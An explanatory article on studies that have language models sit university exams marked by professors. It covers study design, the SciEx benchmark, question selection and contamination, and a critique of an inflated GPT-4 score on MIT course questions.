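# Comparing a chatbot with students on university exams marked by professors

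## What does it mean for a chatbot to sit a university exam?

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers have tested chatbots on the exams that universities set for their own students. They have a language model answer the questions, ask professors or other qualified people to mark the answers, and compare the marks with those of students who took the same exam. Teachers use these studies to judge whether an exam still works when students can use a chatbot. AI researchers get difficult questions from experts, along with human results for comparison.

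A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing until it predicts well which word, or piece of a word, comes next. A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini lets people use a language model through a chat window. When someone enters an exam question, the program calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Many recent models produce a long stretch of working in this way before the answer itself. The question and any instructions the researcher enters are called the prompt. Because the program usually picks each piece partly at random, the same prompt can give different answers, each called a sample. A chatbot therefore "sits" an exam only in a loose sense. It has no exam hall or time limit, and a researcher decides what goes into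 the prompt, how many samples to take and which of them counts.

An item is one exam question, or one part of a question that carries its own marks. A script is one examinee's answers to all the items. A marker gives each answer a mark, which is a number of points, usually with the help of a rubric, the written rules on what earns points. The university then converts the total mark into a grade, such as an A in the United States or a 2:1 in Britain. Marks and grades are different, though everyday English often treats them as the same, because 60 points out of 100 can be a good grade in one course and a fail in another.

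### The stages of a study

Researchers first collect exams from lecturers or public archives, and they need some assurance that the model wasn't trained on the same questions and answers. They also obtain the students' results, either as an average for each question or as complete marks, along with the pass mark and grade boundaries needed to interpret a total such as 60. Next they write the prompt, decide whether the model may search the web or see the lecture notes, and collect one or more answers to each question. Markers then score the answers, and the researchers compare the totals with the students'. Dinh, Mullov and colleagues (2024) followed this order in *SciEx*, using computer science exams from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany, where the lecturers marked the models' answers.

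The labour involved in these studies varies most at the marking stage. For a multiple-choice question, the examiners have already set the correct letter, so a short program can check the model's answer against it. *Alvorada-Bench* (Godoy, 2025) put 4,515 multiple-choice questions from five Brazilian university entrance exams to twenty models under three styles of prompt. The official answer keys were enough to score all 270,900 answers without professors reading them. But a key covers only the final choice, so a model can earn the point through faulty reasoning, and, as Godoy notes, a human examiner would often give partial credit for a sound method.

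Open answers have no such key, because two correct proofs may hardly share a line and a correct explanation can be worded in many ways. The marker has to decide whether an unfamiliar method is valid. At University College London, Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, gave full credit for any valid alternative method with adequate reasoning, and zero for a correct final value reached through flawed steps. Only someone who can follow the physics can apply either rule. Good prose makes marking harder for a non-expert. The Karlsruhe lecturers observed that good language usually goes with good content in students' work, but they saw answers from language models that were well written and poor in content.

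Even experts must decide how strictly to apply a rubric. In the London study, models repeatedly lost marks on one electromagnetism question because they did not state that light is an electromagnetic wave, a step the mark scheme required. Donaldson and colleagues attribute most of these losses to a peculiarity of the scheme rather than a gap in the models' knowledge of physics. The marking rule can affect scores more than the choice of model does. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) covers 615 open questions on business cases. When each criterion in the rubric counted separately, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, earned 88.4%, and the other two models in the comparison scored within seven points of it. All three did much worse when an answer had to meet every criterion.

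### Three claims and the design each one needs

People cite studies of this kind to support three different claims: that the model can answer this material, that a student who handed in its answers would pass, and that the model does better than the students. A small invented exam shows how one of these claims can be true while another is false.

Suppose an introductory economics course ends with a 90-minute closed-book exam worth 20 marks. Item 1 is a multiple-choice question on opportunity cost, item 2 is a calculation of an equilibrium price, and item 3 is a short essay on rent control that should draw on a case from the lectures. The pass mark is 10, and the students average 12. A researcher has a model take the whole exam three times, and a professor marks the three scripts.

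| | Item 1 (4 marks) | Item 2 (6 marks) | Item 3 (10 marks) | Total (20 marks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script A | 4 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Script B | 4 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Script C | 4 | 1 | 8 | 13 |

The same nine answers can be summarized in three ways. The best answers to each item total 4 + 6 + 8 = 18 marks, which suggests that the model can handle nearly all of the material. Two of the three scripts pass and one fails. The average script earns 11.3 marks, slightly less than the average student.

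To find out whether the model can answer the material, a researcher should give it all reasonable help, including a careful prompt, plenty of time and several attempts, and then submit its best answer. A person or program has to choose that answer before it is marked. In the invented exam, the answers were chosen using the professor's marks, so nobody without the solutions could have put together the script worth 18. The London study is an example of this design, which does not involve students. The researchers prompted each model to act as a "top physics student", work step by step and take account of the marks available. They took three samples for every question, each in a fresh chat, but averaged the marks instead of keeping the best, which is more cautious. On eighteen questions, ChatGPT-5.1 averaged between 98% and 100% in each of three branches of physics. This is strong evidence that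 the model can answer the material, but it does not show how students would have done on the same questions.

To test whether a student would pass with the model's answers, the researcher acts like a student who does not know the subject. The researcher pastes in each question, copies out the answer unchanged, and submits the script with the students' scripts so that the marker does not know its origin. In the invented exam, this student hands in whichever script came first, and fails if it is script A. Picking the best answer would spoil the test, because a student who could tell the good calculation in script B from the bad one in script A would hardly need the help. One run is also too few, since the aim is to learn how often such a student would pass.

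Ding, Soldà and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading*, came close to this design at ETH Zurich. They placed solutions by two OpenAI models among the take-home exams of a third-year algorithms course, with 134 student submissions for one exam and 122 for the other. The teaching assistants marked them all without knowing of the experiment. The prompts were simple and included material from the lecture notes only where an exercise depended on a particular result. GPT-4o failed and o1-preview passed. Ding and colleagues call their result a realistic lower bound on what the models can do in a course, but two details of the method arguably raised the scores. A member of the teaching team chose the best of three samples for each exercise, which takes more expertise than a struggling student is likely to have. The same person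 also removed headings and other telltale formatting to keep the markers unaware, which is more work than the laziest student would do.

Passing an exam is also only part of passing a course. For *The Lazy Student's Dream* (2025), Puthumanaillam, Bretl and Ornik scored uncorrected ChatGPT answers to about 115 pieces of coursework and exam questions from a control engineering course at the University of Illinois. ChatGPT's total was 82.24%, against a class average of 84.99%, and both correspond to a B. It scored above the class average on the exams, at 89.72% to 84.81%, but far below it on the programming projects, at 64.34% to 80.99%. Even this took slightly more than minimal effort, because the best total came from prompts that included the relevant lecture notes. In the programming course studied in *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025), a student could probably have passed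 the remote homework with GPT-4, but not the course, which also required students to demonstrate their understanding under supervision.

The claim that the model does better than the students requires equal conditions, and these are the hardest to arrange. In the invented exam, the students had 90 minutes and no books. The model had no time limit and had very likely met several economics textbooks in training, but it had not attended the lectures, which helped with item 3. Dinh and colleagues acknowledge that their own comparison was unequal in both directions. Without time pressure, the models could write longer answers, which raises the chance that something in them is correct, while the students had studied the course material specifically for the exam. The lecturers could also recognise which answers came from a model. Given such differences, a reader could conclude very little from a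 score of 11.3 against 12, or from 13 against 12.

A model's lead over students in one subject is also weak evidence of a lead in another. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) compares models with candidates on eighteen Vietnamese exams. The 2025 mathematics exam was the hardest for the candidates, who averaged 4.78 out of 10, but the model Qwen3.5-27B scored a perfect 10. Ranking the exams by the candidates' marks and by that model's marks gave two almost unrelated orders, with a correlation of 0.04, where 1 means identical order. A model's high mark is therefore a poor guide to how hard an exam is for people.

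### From passing to the top of the scale

In 2023 the usual question was whether a chatbot could pass at all. Law professors at the University of Maryland have since repeatedly tested chatbots on their own final exams, grading them on the same curve as their students, which sets grades by rank within the group. According to the abstract in The Faculty Lounge's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+* (2025), GPT-4-turbo would have received grades between B+ and D, and three semesters later OpenAI's o3 earned three A+s, with a B as its lowest grade. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 GPT-5.5 received seven grades in the A range, two of them A+, and one B+. The professors saw no clear improvement over o3 and described the result as "far short of superhuman", but warned that with so few exams, chance could have affected the results.

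A flat result can mean that the models have stopped improving on this kind of work, or that their scores are already too close to the maximum to show improvement. It is not possible to tell which from the Maryland grades, since most of GPT-5.5's were still below the top grade. In the London physics study, the second explanation is much more plausible, because Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lighter and earlier model, scored 100% on the quantum mechanics questions, as did ChatGPT-5.1. Donaldson and colleagues call this a ceiling effect, where several models earn nearly all the marks and the exam can no longer be used to tell which of them is stronger.

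*It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (Jung, 2026) reports a newspaper's test of chatbots on South Korea's university entrance exam in November 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 answered all 74 English reading and mathematics questions correctly. The free version of ChatGPT got all 28 English questions right but only 32 of the 46 in mathematics. Timings, settings and the use of tools differed, so this was not a controlled ranking, but the gap is a reminder that "a chatbot" can mean very different products at the same time.

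The strongest models now score near full marks, so attention has moved to what an exam can still measure, in a model or in a student who has access to one. At Brown University, the average in one economics course fell from 95.7 on a take-home midterm to 48.8 on a supervised final. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (Topaz and Bahl, 2026) shows that the scores alone cannot establish whether AI was the reason. Some teachers now grade students on how well they understand their work as well as on the work itself. In the programming exercises described in *Explain Your Code* (2026), at least 98.8% of students scored 90 or more when automated tests checked their code, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 2 points. Scores varied more on an oral examination about the same exercises, with standard deviations between 8.79 and 12.57.

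## How does one such benchmark work from start to finish?

SciEx is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which researchers compare models, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. Dinh and colleagues presented it in Miami in November 2024 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. It is a convenient example because they published the questions, the models' answers and the lecturers' marks as well as the results. Its scores are now out of date, but anyone who runs such a study still has to make the same decisions.

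### What the lecturers supplied

The lecturers contributed ten exams from nine computer science courses taught between 2022 and 2024, including two from the databases course. The subjects range from computer graphics and human–computer interaction to theoretical computer science, where most questions require a proof. Three exams are only in English, five are only in German, and two are in both languages.

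The exams contain 154 different questions. For each one, the lecturers provided the maximum number of points and a difficulty label. They rated 51 questions easy, 71 medium and 32 hard. They also supplied reference answers for 120 questions and the students' average mark for 117. Dinh and colleagues asked only for averages, to protect the students' privacy. The data can therefore show whether a model did better than the average student, but not how many students it beat.

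One five-point question in the natural language processing exam is about a program that finds passages likely to answer a query. The program turns each passage and query into a list of numbers, then picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. During training, it learns to move matching pairs closer together and other pairs further apart. For two of the five points, the student has to explain what would go wrong if the program were trained only on matching pairs. A good answer might be that the program could give every text the same numbers, which would put matching pairs close together but make it impossible to distinguish relevant passages from irrelevant ones.

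### From exam paper to marked answer

The researchers converted the exams from various file formats to JSON, a text format they used to label each part of a question and record where its images were stored. They then gave each model one question at a time, with its subquestions. In the prompt, they told the model that it was a university student and should answer in the language of the exam.

The researchers tested seven models on the exams. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's GPT-4V and GPT-3.5 ran on their developers' computers. The researchers ran the other four, Mixtral, Qwen, Mistral and Llava, on their own hardware. They used compressed copies of Qwen and Mixtral, storing each of Qwen's internal numbers in two bits and each of Mixtral's in five. Compression as heavy as Qwen's can make a model less accurate, so Qwen's result may understate the full version's ability.

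The researchers also had to improvise with images, which appear in 33 of the 154 questions and which only three of the models could process. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4V accepted several images at once, so the researchers wrote a caption on each image and used the same caption in the question to refer to it. Llava accepted only one image, so they joined each question's images into one, separated by blank space. The other four models received only the text, so they answered about a fifth of the questions without the images the students had.

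None of the models could draw, so when an exam required students to draw on a figure, the prompt told the model to describe the drawing in words. Some descriptions were good, but sometimes a model gave only the location of an image file that did not exist. Even a good description is not quite the same task as drawing, because it can leave open the exact position of a line that a student would have to put in a definite place.

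The models gave 1,120 answers in total, or 160 each. That is slightly more than the number of different questions, presumably because the models answered some of the bilingual ones in both languages.

The answers then went back to the lecturers, most of whom had designed the questions. They were told to mark the answers as they would mark students' work. Each lecturer logged in to a purpose-built interface, chose an exam and selected an examinee identified only by a number. The screen showed the question, the answer and a box for the mark. Because the interface hid the models' names, a lecturer who expected GPT-4V to do well could not easily favour it. Only one expert marked each answer, so agreement between lecturers could not be measured.

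To compare exams with different totals, Dinh and colleagues divided each examinee's points by the maximum and averaged the percentages across exams. They also converted the points into German grades on scales that the lecturers had set for each exam. These grades run from 1.0 (best) to 5.0 (worst), and 4.0 is the lowest pass.

### What the marks showed

The table gives the averages for all exams, and for the questions in English that had no images.

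| Examinee | All questions: mark | All questions: German grade | English, no images: mark | English, no images: German grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 59.4% | 2.4 | 69.2% | 1.6 |
| GPT-4V | 58.2% | 2.5 | 70.8% | 1.4 |
| Student average | 45.3% | 3.1 | 56.5% | 2.4 |
| Mixtral | 41.1% | 3.5 | 61.2% | 2.0 |
| Qwen | 35.4% | 3.7 | 56.8% | 2.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.8% | 3.9 | 47.8% | 2.9 |
| Mistral | 25.9% | 4.2 | 48.0% | 3.2 |
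| Llava | 21.5% | 4.3 | 42.4% | 3.5 |

Across all questions, only Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4V did better than the students, by 14.1 and 12.9 percentage points. The students averaged less than half the points, so the two models beat them with marks that look mediocre on their own. The two models are too close to rank, and GPT-4V scored higher on the English questions without images.

Five of the seven models had a passing average grade, but only Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4V passed the theoretical computer science exam. Even their proofs often failed, sometimes at the same step where students' proofs fail.

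The students and most of the weaker models did worse on questions labelled as harder. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4V did better on the hard questions than on the easy ones, and their lead over the students was largest on the hard questions. Dinh and colleagues also correlated each model's marks with the students' average marks, question by question, and found values between 0.4 and 0.6. Squaring these values shows that a straight-line relationship with the students' marks can account for between 16% and 36% of the variation in a model's marks. A question that students found easy was therefore somewhat more likely to be easy for a model, but there were many exceptions. Some of these are due to chance, because a single answer to a short question is a rough measure of what a model can do.

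Dinh and colleagues suggest two other reasons. Some exams repeat a type of question every year, so students learn a routine for solving it and the lecturer calls it easy, but it may be hard for a model that has never seen the routine. The models of the time were also poor at simple operations with numbers, which lecturers may label easy, and good at long explanations, which lecturers may label hard. The lecturers' comments fit the second reason. Models miscounted the words in a text and had trouble comparing numbers, but could fairly easily answer questions on deep learning or computer graphics that a student could answer by memorising the lectures.

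Every model except GPT-3.5 beat the student average on the English questions, while on the German ones the models had smaller leads or fell behind. Dinh and colleagues conclude that the models were better in English. That is plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it because only 38 of the 154 questions exist in both languages. Many of the others come from different courses, so a difference in subject could produce the same pattern.

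Mistral and Llava are among the models that beat the students on the English questions, yet in the table both score below the students on the English questions without images. This is probably because the marks were combined differently. The comparison by language weights every question equally, while the table gives more weight to questions worth more points. For example, on an exam with one question worth 2 points and another worth 10, a model might earn 2 and 3 points, and the average student 1 and 6. If both questions count equally, the model leads by 65% to 55%. If the points are added up first, the students lead by 58% to 42%. Readers therefore need to know which calculation a study used before they can interpret a small lead.

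Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4V still beat the students on questions with images, but by a smaller margin than on questions without images. Llava, which could also process images, was far behind.

### Which way the limitations push the result

Dinh and colleagues give several reasons to be careful with the comparison, including that the models had no time limit, which favours them. Students who know the material may still run out of time before finishing a question, which lowers the student average. An exam with a generous deadline mostly avoids this problem. In the algorithms course at ETH Zurich, described above, Ding and colleagues compared models with students who had two weeks to solve four exercises.

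With unlimited time, the models also wrote longer answers, some even when the question asked for a brief one. Dinh and colleagues expect this to have raised the marks, but how much it helps depends on the marker. A model that lists six possible reasons will do well if the marker gives a point for every correct statement and ignores the rest, but the extra length can hurt if the marker deducts points for errors. Some models made a claim and then argued for the opposite, which a strict marker would penalise.

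The lecturers also knew that they were marking a machine, and it is unclear whether this raised or lowered the marks. A lecturer who distrusts chatbots may look harder for mistakes, while one who is impressed by fluent prose may overlook a gap in the argument. Hiding the models' names made the comparison between models fairer, but not the comparison with students. The researchers could not easily mix the models' answers with students' answers because students usually write their exams by hand. Even if all the answers had been typed, lecturers might have recognized the models' answers because they often repeated the question. Handwriting was not a problem at ETH Zurich, where every student had to submit a typeset document.

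The students had a clear advantage because they had prepared for these particular exams. This mattered especially in human–computer interaction, where the lecturers noticed that the models lacked the context of the course. The advantage is not a flaw if the benchmark is meant to show whether a model could pass the course, since the exam should partly test knowledge of the course. But as a measure of how much computer science the model knows, its mark is probably too low. The same issue came up in the law exams at the University of Maryland. According to TaxProf Blog, OpenAI's o3 received its lowest grade in administrative law because the overruling of *Chevron*, a leading precedent, came after the model's training cut-off.

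The last limitation is that the benchmark has only ten exams, which does not favour either side but gives each exam a lot of influence. If a model had scored 20 percentage points higher on one exam, its average would have risen by 2 points, which is more than the difference between Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4V. Claude's lead over the students is more secure, because removing it would take a change of that size on about seven exams. The results for hard questions and for questions with images are less certain than the overall averages, since each is based on just over thirty questions.

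### Newer models

Adding a model to SciEx in the same way would require the lecturers to mark about 160 more answers, so Dinh and colleagues also tested language models as automatic graders. *Knockout LLM Assessment* (Sandan, Dinh and Niehues, 2025), a follow-up from the same university, used the 1,120 marked answers to improve this kind of grading but added no new examinees. The lecturers' marks therefore cover only models from early 2024 or before, and the 59.4% for Claude 3 Opus does not show what a current model would score.

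A more recent study from the University of Tartu in Estonia has a similar design. In *Revisiting the Performance of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Introductory Object-Oriented Programming Assessments*, Lepp and Kaimre (2026) gave five chatbots the two programming tests and the final exam from a first-year Java programming course. They used the original Estonian questions without carefully designed prompts, marked the answers by the course's own criteria and compared the results with those of earlier students. All five chatbots scored above the student average and often earned full marks on the longer programming tasks.

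This was an introductory course in a single subject, so its scores are not comparable with those from Karlsruhe. But some of the same weaknesses appeared. The chatbots did poorly on questions that required interpreting an image, and they still had trouble with some of the more abstract concepts in the course. They also occasionally wrote programs that did not compile, meaning the computer could not translate them into a form it can run. On the course's programming tests, such a program earns zero points, however good the rest of it is.

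Lepp and Kaimre also compared their results with an evaluation from a year earlier and found that the chatbots had improved on most of the assessments. SciEx has no comparable measure of progress because each model took the exams only once.

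## Which exam questions should be used, and has the model already seen them?

The Karlsruhe researchers used complete exams. Many other studies use a question bank, a collection of separate questions from exams, homework and exercise sheets. A bank is easier to put together and can cover more subjects, but scores on it are weak evidence that a model would pass a course.

### Whole exams and question banks

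An examiner decides how much each topic counts and how many of the marks are easy to get. The pass mark applies only to that mix. If a researcher drops some questions and adds others, a score of 50% no longer means what the examiner intended.

Borges, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?*, compiled a bank of 5,579 questions from 50 courses at EPFL, a technical university in Switzerland. They acknowledge that the bank might contain equal shares of assignment and exam questions for a course in which assignments count for 10% of the grade and the exam for 90%. Suppose a model earns 80% on the assignments and 45% on the exam questions. It would average 62.5% on the bank but only 48.5% under the course's weights, so it would fail a course with a pass mark of 50% despite scoring above that mark on the bank. The bank also left out labs and projects, and a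 wrong multiple-choice answer scored zero even where the course would have deducted points.

A model's result can depend on which parts of an exam are used. The qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts, has two parts. Candidates answer 50 multiple-choice questions for up to 100 points, then have two hours to write a legal judgment for another 100. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave both parts to three models. The models did well enough on the multiple-choice questions, but none passed the written part, so using only the multiple-choice questions would have made them look ready for the job.

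Using a whole exam supports a narrower but firmer claim, because nobody has to estimate what the chatbot would have scored under the real rules. In *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023), researchers copied ChatGPT's answers by hand onto an exam sheet, and the markers graded it blind alongside 200 students' scripts. ChatGPT earned 20.5 of 40 points, a narrow pass.

To repeat the comparison, a researcher needs the questions, the points for every part, all figures and appendices, the list of permitted aids, the reference answers, and any corrections the lecturer announced during the exam. If the students had a formula sheet and the model does not, the model has to recall formulas that the students only had to apply.

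### From the exam paper to the prompt

Lecturers often reuse their questions, so they have good reason to care where an exam ends up. At EPFL, an ethics board approved the data collection, teachers contributed their material voluntarily, and Borges and colleagues used it only with the owner's permission. A researcher should also ask whether the permission covers sending the questions to a company's servers and publishing them afterwards.

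Converting the exam to text can introduce errors. For example, x² may become x2, or a table may lose its columns. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson avoided most of these errors in 2023 when he gave GPT-4 an exam on quantum computing. He entered the exam's LaTeX source, the code lecturers use to typeset formulas, and supplied the circuit diagrams as code too. This preserves the information but changes the task slightly, because the code lists the parts of a circuit, which a student has to read off the drawing. When several questions shared an introduction, Borges and colleagues repeated it with each question, because the model would otherwise have received the later ones without it.

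An exam is usually best left in its original language. A translation can make a technical term less precise or hint at the answer, and the students answered the original wording. If a translation is unavoidable, someone who teaches the subject should check it.

Some questions are impossible to answer, either because the conversion damaged them or because they were faulty to begin with. A simple check is to ask a teaching assistant who has not seen the original to solve each question from the converted text. The researcher should remove any broken question from the students' totals as well as the model's. The check and the removals have to happen before anyone marks the model's answers. Otherwise, the researcher may be tempted to look for faults only in the questions that the model got wrong.

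Some questions, such as "apply the method from week 6", are clear to students but can't be understood without the lectures. The researcher can leave such a question as it is, add the relevant page of the lecture notes, or remove it. Leaving it suits a test of whether a student would pass by submitting the model's answers, and adding the notes suits a test of whether the model can do the work. Removing it is the hardest choice to justify, because it takes away marks on which the students had an advantage.

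### What leaving out the diagrams does to a score

Suppose students average 72% on a 100-point exam in which 30 points require reading or drawing a diagram. A researcher tests the model only on the other 70 points, and it earns 60 of them, or 86%. If it had taken the whole exam, it would have earned 9 of the 30 diagram points and scored 69%, which is below the student average.

| | Text items (70 points) | Diagram items (30 points) | Whole exam (100 points) |
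|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 60 (86%) | 9 (30%) | 69 (69%) |
| Student average | 48 (69%) | 24 (80%) | 72 (72%) |

The model's 86% is not comparable with the students' 72%, because the two figures come from different sets of items. On the same 70 points, the students average 69%, so the model leads by 17 percentage points. On the whole exam, it trails by 3. Both results are correct, but only the second is about the exam the students took. A researcher who cannot test the diagram items can still give limits for the model's total. With 60 points from the text items, the total must lie between 60 and 90, which is too wide a range to show whether the model would have beaten the students.

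Exclusions of this kind are common. *Collaborative intelligence in AI* left out 51 of 376 questions from the United States medical licensing exam because they contained images or tables. At EPFL, Borges and colleagues kept only about 43% of the collected questions in the bank, for this and other reasons, and they think this raised the scores. The strongest current models can process images, so there is less reason to exclude such questions. A text-only score is still useful for comparing these models with ones that cannot see the figures, but it should appear beside the score for the whole exam.

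### How a model can have seen the exam

Contamination is the model's exposure to the exam questions or their answers before or during the test. The most obvious source is published exams, since universities and examining bodies put past papers online, often with solutions, and developers train their models on text from the web. This exposure matters if it made the right answer more likely, even if the model cannot recite the paper.

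Near-copies are harder to deal with, because lecturers tend to write new exams by varying old ones. The computer scientists who tested ChatGPT on their algorithms exam warned that the questions resembled other exams, homework and teaching material online. This resemblance does little harm to the claim that a student would pass with the model's answers, since students practise on past papers too and next year's exam will probably look like this year's. But it seriously weakens any claim that the model can solve unfamiliar problems.

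Developers can search their training data for test questions, but they can easily miss near-copies. *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* criticises the check OpenAI used for GPT-4, which searched the training text for three random 50-character passages from each question. If someone changes the names and numbers in a question, the search may find no match. Comparing texts by meaning would catch more of these cases, but there is no objective way to decide how similar is too similar. Outside researchers usually cannot run either check because they do not have the training data.

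Researchers can also cause contamination. Prompts often include a few solved questions to show the model what a good answer looks like, and the most helpful examples are those most similar to the question being asked. In one of their prompts, Borges and colleagues gave the model the most similar question in the bank along with its solution. They had removed duplicates first, but a version of the same question with different numbers could have remained. It is safer to take examples from a different exam and check them by eye.

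Finally, a model that can search the web may find the exam and its solutions during the test, even if the exam was published after the model's training cut-off. The researcher can switch search off or limit it to a fixed collection of documents. In some of the Polish tests, the models could search a library of legal texts, but they couldn't look up the exam's solutions there because the exam was new. If web search is part of what the study tests, the researcher should save the searches and the pages the model opened, so that others can check whether it found the answer or worked it out.

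### Unpublished, recent and altered questions

An exam that has never been online avoids the first problem. Aaronson chose one that, as far as he knew, had never appeared on the public internet, and GPT-4 scored 69 out of 100, against a student average of 74.4. But other researchers cannot easily check a result on secret questions, and a former student may have posted them without the lecturer knowing. Questions also become less secret as they are used. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* excluded the 2018 and 2024 editions of Japan's medical licensing exam because the same researchers had used them in earlier studies. Another option is to write new questions, as researchers did for a study of the Thai bar exam, but the model's score cannot be compared with students' scores until students have answered them too.

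A more common approach is to use an exam published after the training cut-off. The Japanese researchers used the 2025 exam, whose questions and answers the health ministry released on 28 April 2025. Their four models had cut-offs ranging from September 2024 for GPT-5 to March 2025 for Claude Opus 4.1, and the researchers concluded that no model had had access to the exam.

A training cut-off before the exam date does not quite prove that the model has not seen the questions. After the first stage of training, developers train a model further on smaller, more specialised datasets. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) points out that the published cut-off usually refers only to the first stage. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a cut-off of January 2025 but came out in February 2026, so its later training could have included the July 2025 physics olympiad on which it was tested. The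 same objection applies to the Japanese study, because GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude Opus 4.1 all came out in July or August 2025, months after the ministry had published the answers.

It is therefore safer to use an exam first held after the model's release than one first held after its training cut-off. A model that already exists when an exam first takes place cannot have trained on it, unless the company later updates the model under the same name. Karp and colleagues had the models take a new exam under the same rules as the human candidates. They had prepared their system on five past exams, with 250 multiple-choice questions and five written cases, and used only the finished version on the day. The drawback is that the same exam may not be new to the next model, because its developer may have trained it on the questions.

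Researchers can also alter old questions and see whether the score falls. *MathConstruct* (2025) used GPT-4o to reword a set of competition mathematics problems and compared models' results on the two versions. Most models did about equally well on both, but o1-mini did 4.0% worse on the reworded problems, with a margin of error of 3.6%. That would normally count as a real difference, but it was no longer significant after a correction for testing twelve models. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in twelve tests is 46%.

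A good result on reworded questions is some evidence that the model hasn't seen the originals, but a model that has learned the solution may recognise the problem in other words. Changing the numbers is a stronger test, but it can make a question easier or harder, in which case the students' average for the original question no longer applies. For example, an integral with a simple solution may need a page of algebra once the numbers change.

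### Comparing scores before and after the training cut-off

If a model scores well because it has seen the questions, it should do better on old exams than on new ones. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports a test of this that compared three models' results on competition problems requiring a proof, from before and after each model's cut-off. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the largest effect, performing 14.4% better on the older problems.

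This is a warning sign, but weak evidence of contamination. Only 29 problems, a fifth of the set, came from after the cut-off. If each were marked right or wrong and the model solved about half, chance alone could move its score on them by about 18 percentage points either way. All three models did better on older problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but the effect was mixed or reversed in two other competitions. The researchers suspect that differences in difficulty played a part, and they based their main comparison on the 29 newer problems.

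Student results can help show whether a model scored lower on a new exam because the exam was harder or because the model had already seen the old one. Suppose the model's mark falls from 80% on the old exam to 70% on the new one, while the students' average falls from 62% to 55%. The new exam was evidently harder, which accounts for about 7 of the model's 10 lost points. Prior exposure to the old exam may explain the other 3. This comparison works only if the two groups of students were about equally strong. Even then, the estimate is rough because questions that are harder for students are not always harder for models.

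Several recent studies of medical exams found little sign that having seen the questions before raised models' scores. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) covers the English versions of the exams for doctors and dentists. Scores did not fall consistently on recent editions, and in several cases a model did about as well on the 2025 exams as on those from 2020 to 2024. In *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations*, the strongest models scored close to 100% on the text questions of every exam. GPT-5.4 ranged from 96.5% to 100% across twelve sittings of the second state exam. Scores this high leave little room for improvement, so they would stay flat across the years whether or not the models had seen some of the exams.

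Scores on old and new questions can't be compared if all the questions are old. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Clinical Audiology (AUDIOLOGYBENCH)* used 67 case studies from books published between 2020 and 2023 that predate all four models, so the researchers looked instead at the kinds of mistakes the models made. The models were worst at interpreting hearing tests, where 95 of 268 answers contained a critical error. A model that had memorised the textbook cases should have done well on these questions in particular, so wholesale memorisation is unlikely, but the models could still have remembered some of the cases.

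### The paper that gave GPT-4 a perfect score at MIT

In June 2023, Zhang, Florin and colleagues reported in *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* that GPT-4 had scored 100% on questions from MIT's undergraduate degrees in mathematics and in electrical engineering and computer science. They had collected 4,550 question parts from 30 courses, converted the files to text with the program Mathpix, and corrected the result by hand. For the test, they drew 288 questions at random from those that had solutions and no images.

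Even a genuine score of 100% would not have shown that GPT-4 could earn a degree, because about 62% of the question parts came from homework and only 9% from final exams. A random selection of 288 also doesn't match the exam for any course.

GPT-4 reached the perfect score through repeated attempts. It first answered every question without examples and marked its own answers from 0 to 5 against the reference answers, which gave a score of 90%. It then retried the questions without full marks, with the three most similar questions and their solutions in the prompt, and the score rose to 93%. In further rounds, it had to reason step by step, criticise its own answers and answer as various named experts, which raised the score to 95%, 97% and finally 100%. The score could not fall, because GPT-4 never had to retry a question that had already earned full marks.

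Three MIT students, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, criticised the paper's questions. According to a Chinese account of their critique, 新智元's *GPT-4拿MIT满分遭质疑!爆火论文数据集漏洞百出,马库斯、LeCun震惊* (2023), at least ten of the 288 could not be solved with the information given. One was a variation on "problem 2", but problem 2 was missing, and another was a statement with no question in it. Full marks on such questions meant that the answers had leaked into the prompts or that the marking was wrong. Fourteen questions were duplicates or differed from another question by only a few characters.

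The students found problems with both the prompts and the marking. Many of the "similar" examples were nearly identical to the question, so the prompt contained the solution. In one part of the code, two inputs were swapped, so the prompt told GPT-4 that it was the exam question and asked it to answer the name of an expert. The code also used the reference answers to decide when to stop trying. It allowed up to fifteen marked attempts per question, from three experts with three prompts and two revisions each. About 16% of the test was multiple choice, and someone guessing at random among four options has a 99% chance of picking the right one at least once in fifteen tries.

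The leaked examples can explain only part of the inflated score, since GPT-4 scored 90% before it received any. Chowdhuri and colleagues reran this first stage and, with other volunteers, marked 96 of the answers. About 58% were correct and 32% incorrect, with the rest invalid or mostly correct. Their marking was preliminary, but even if all the remaining answers had counted as correct, the score would have been 68%. The automatic marking was probably a larger problem than the leaked examples, although differences in the prompts or in the version of GPT-4 may also explain some of the gap between the two scores.

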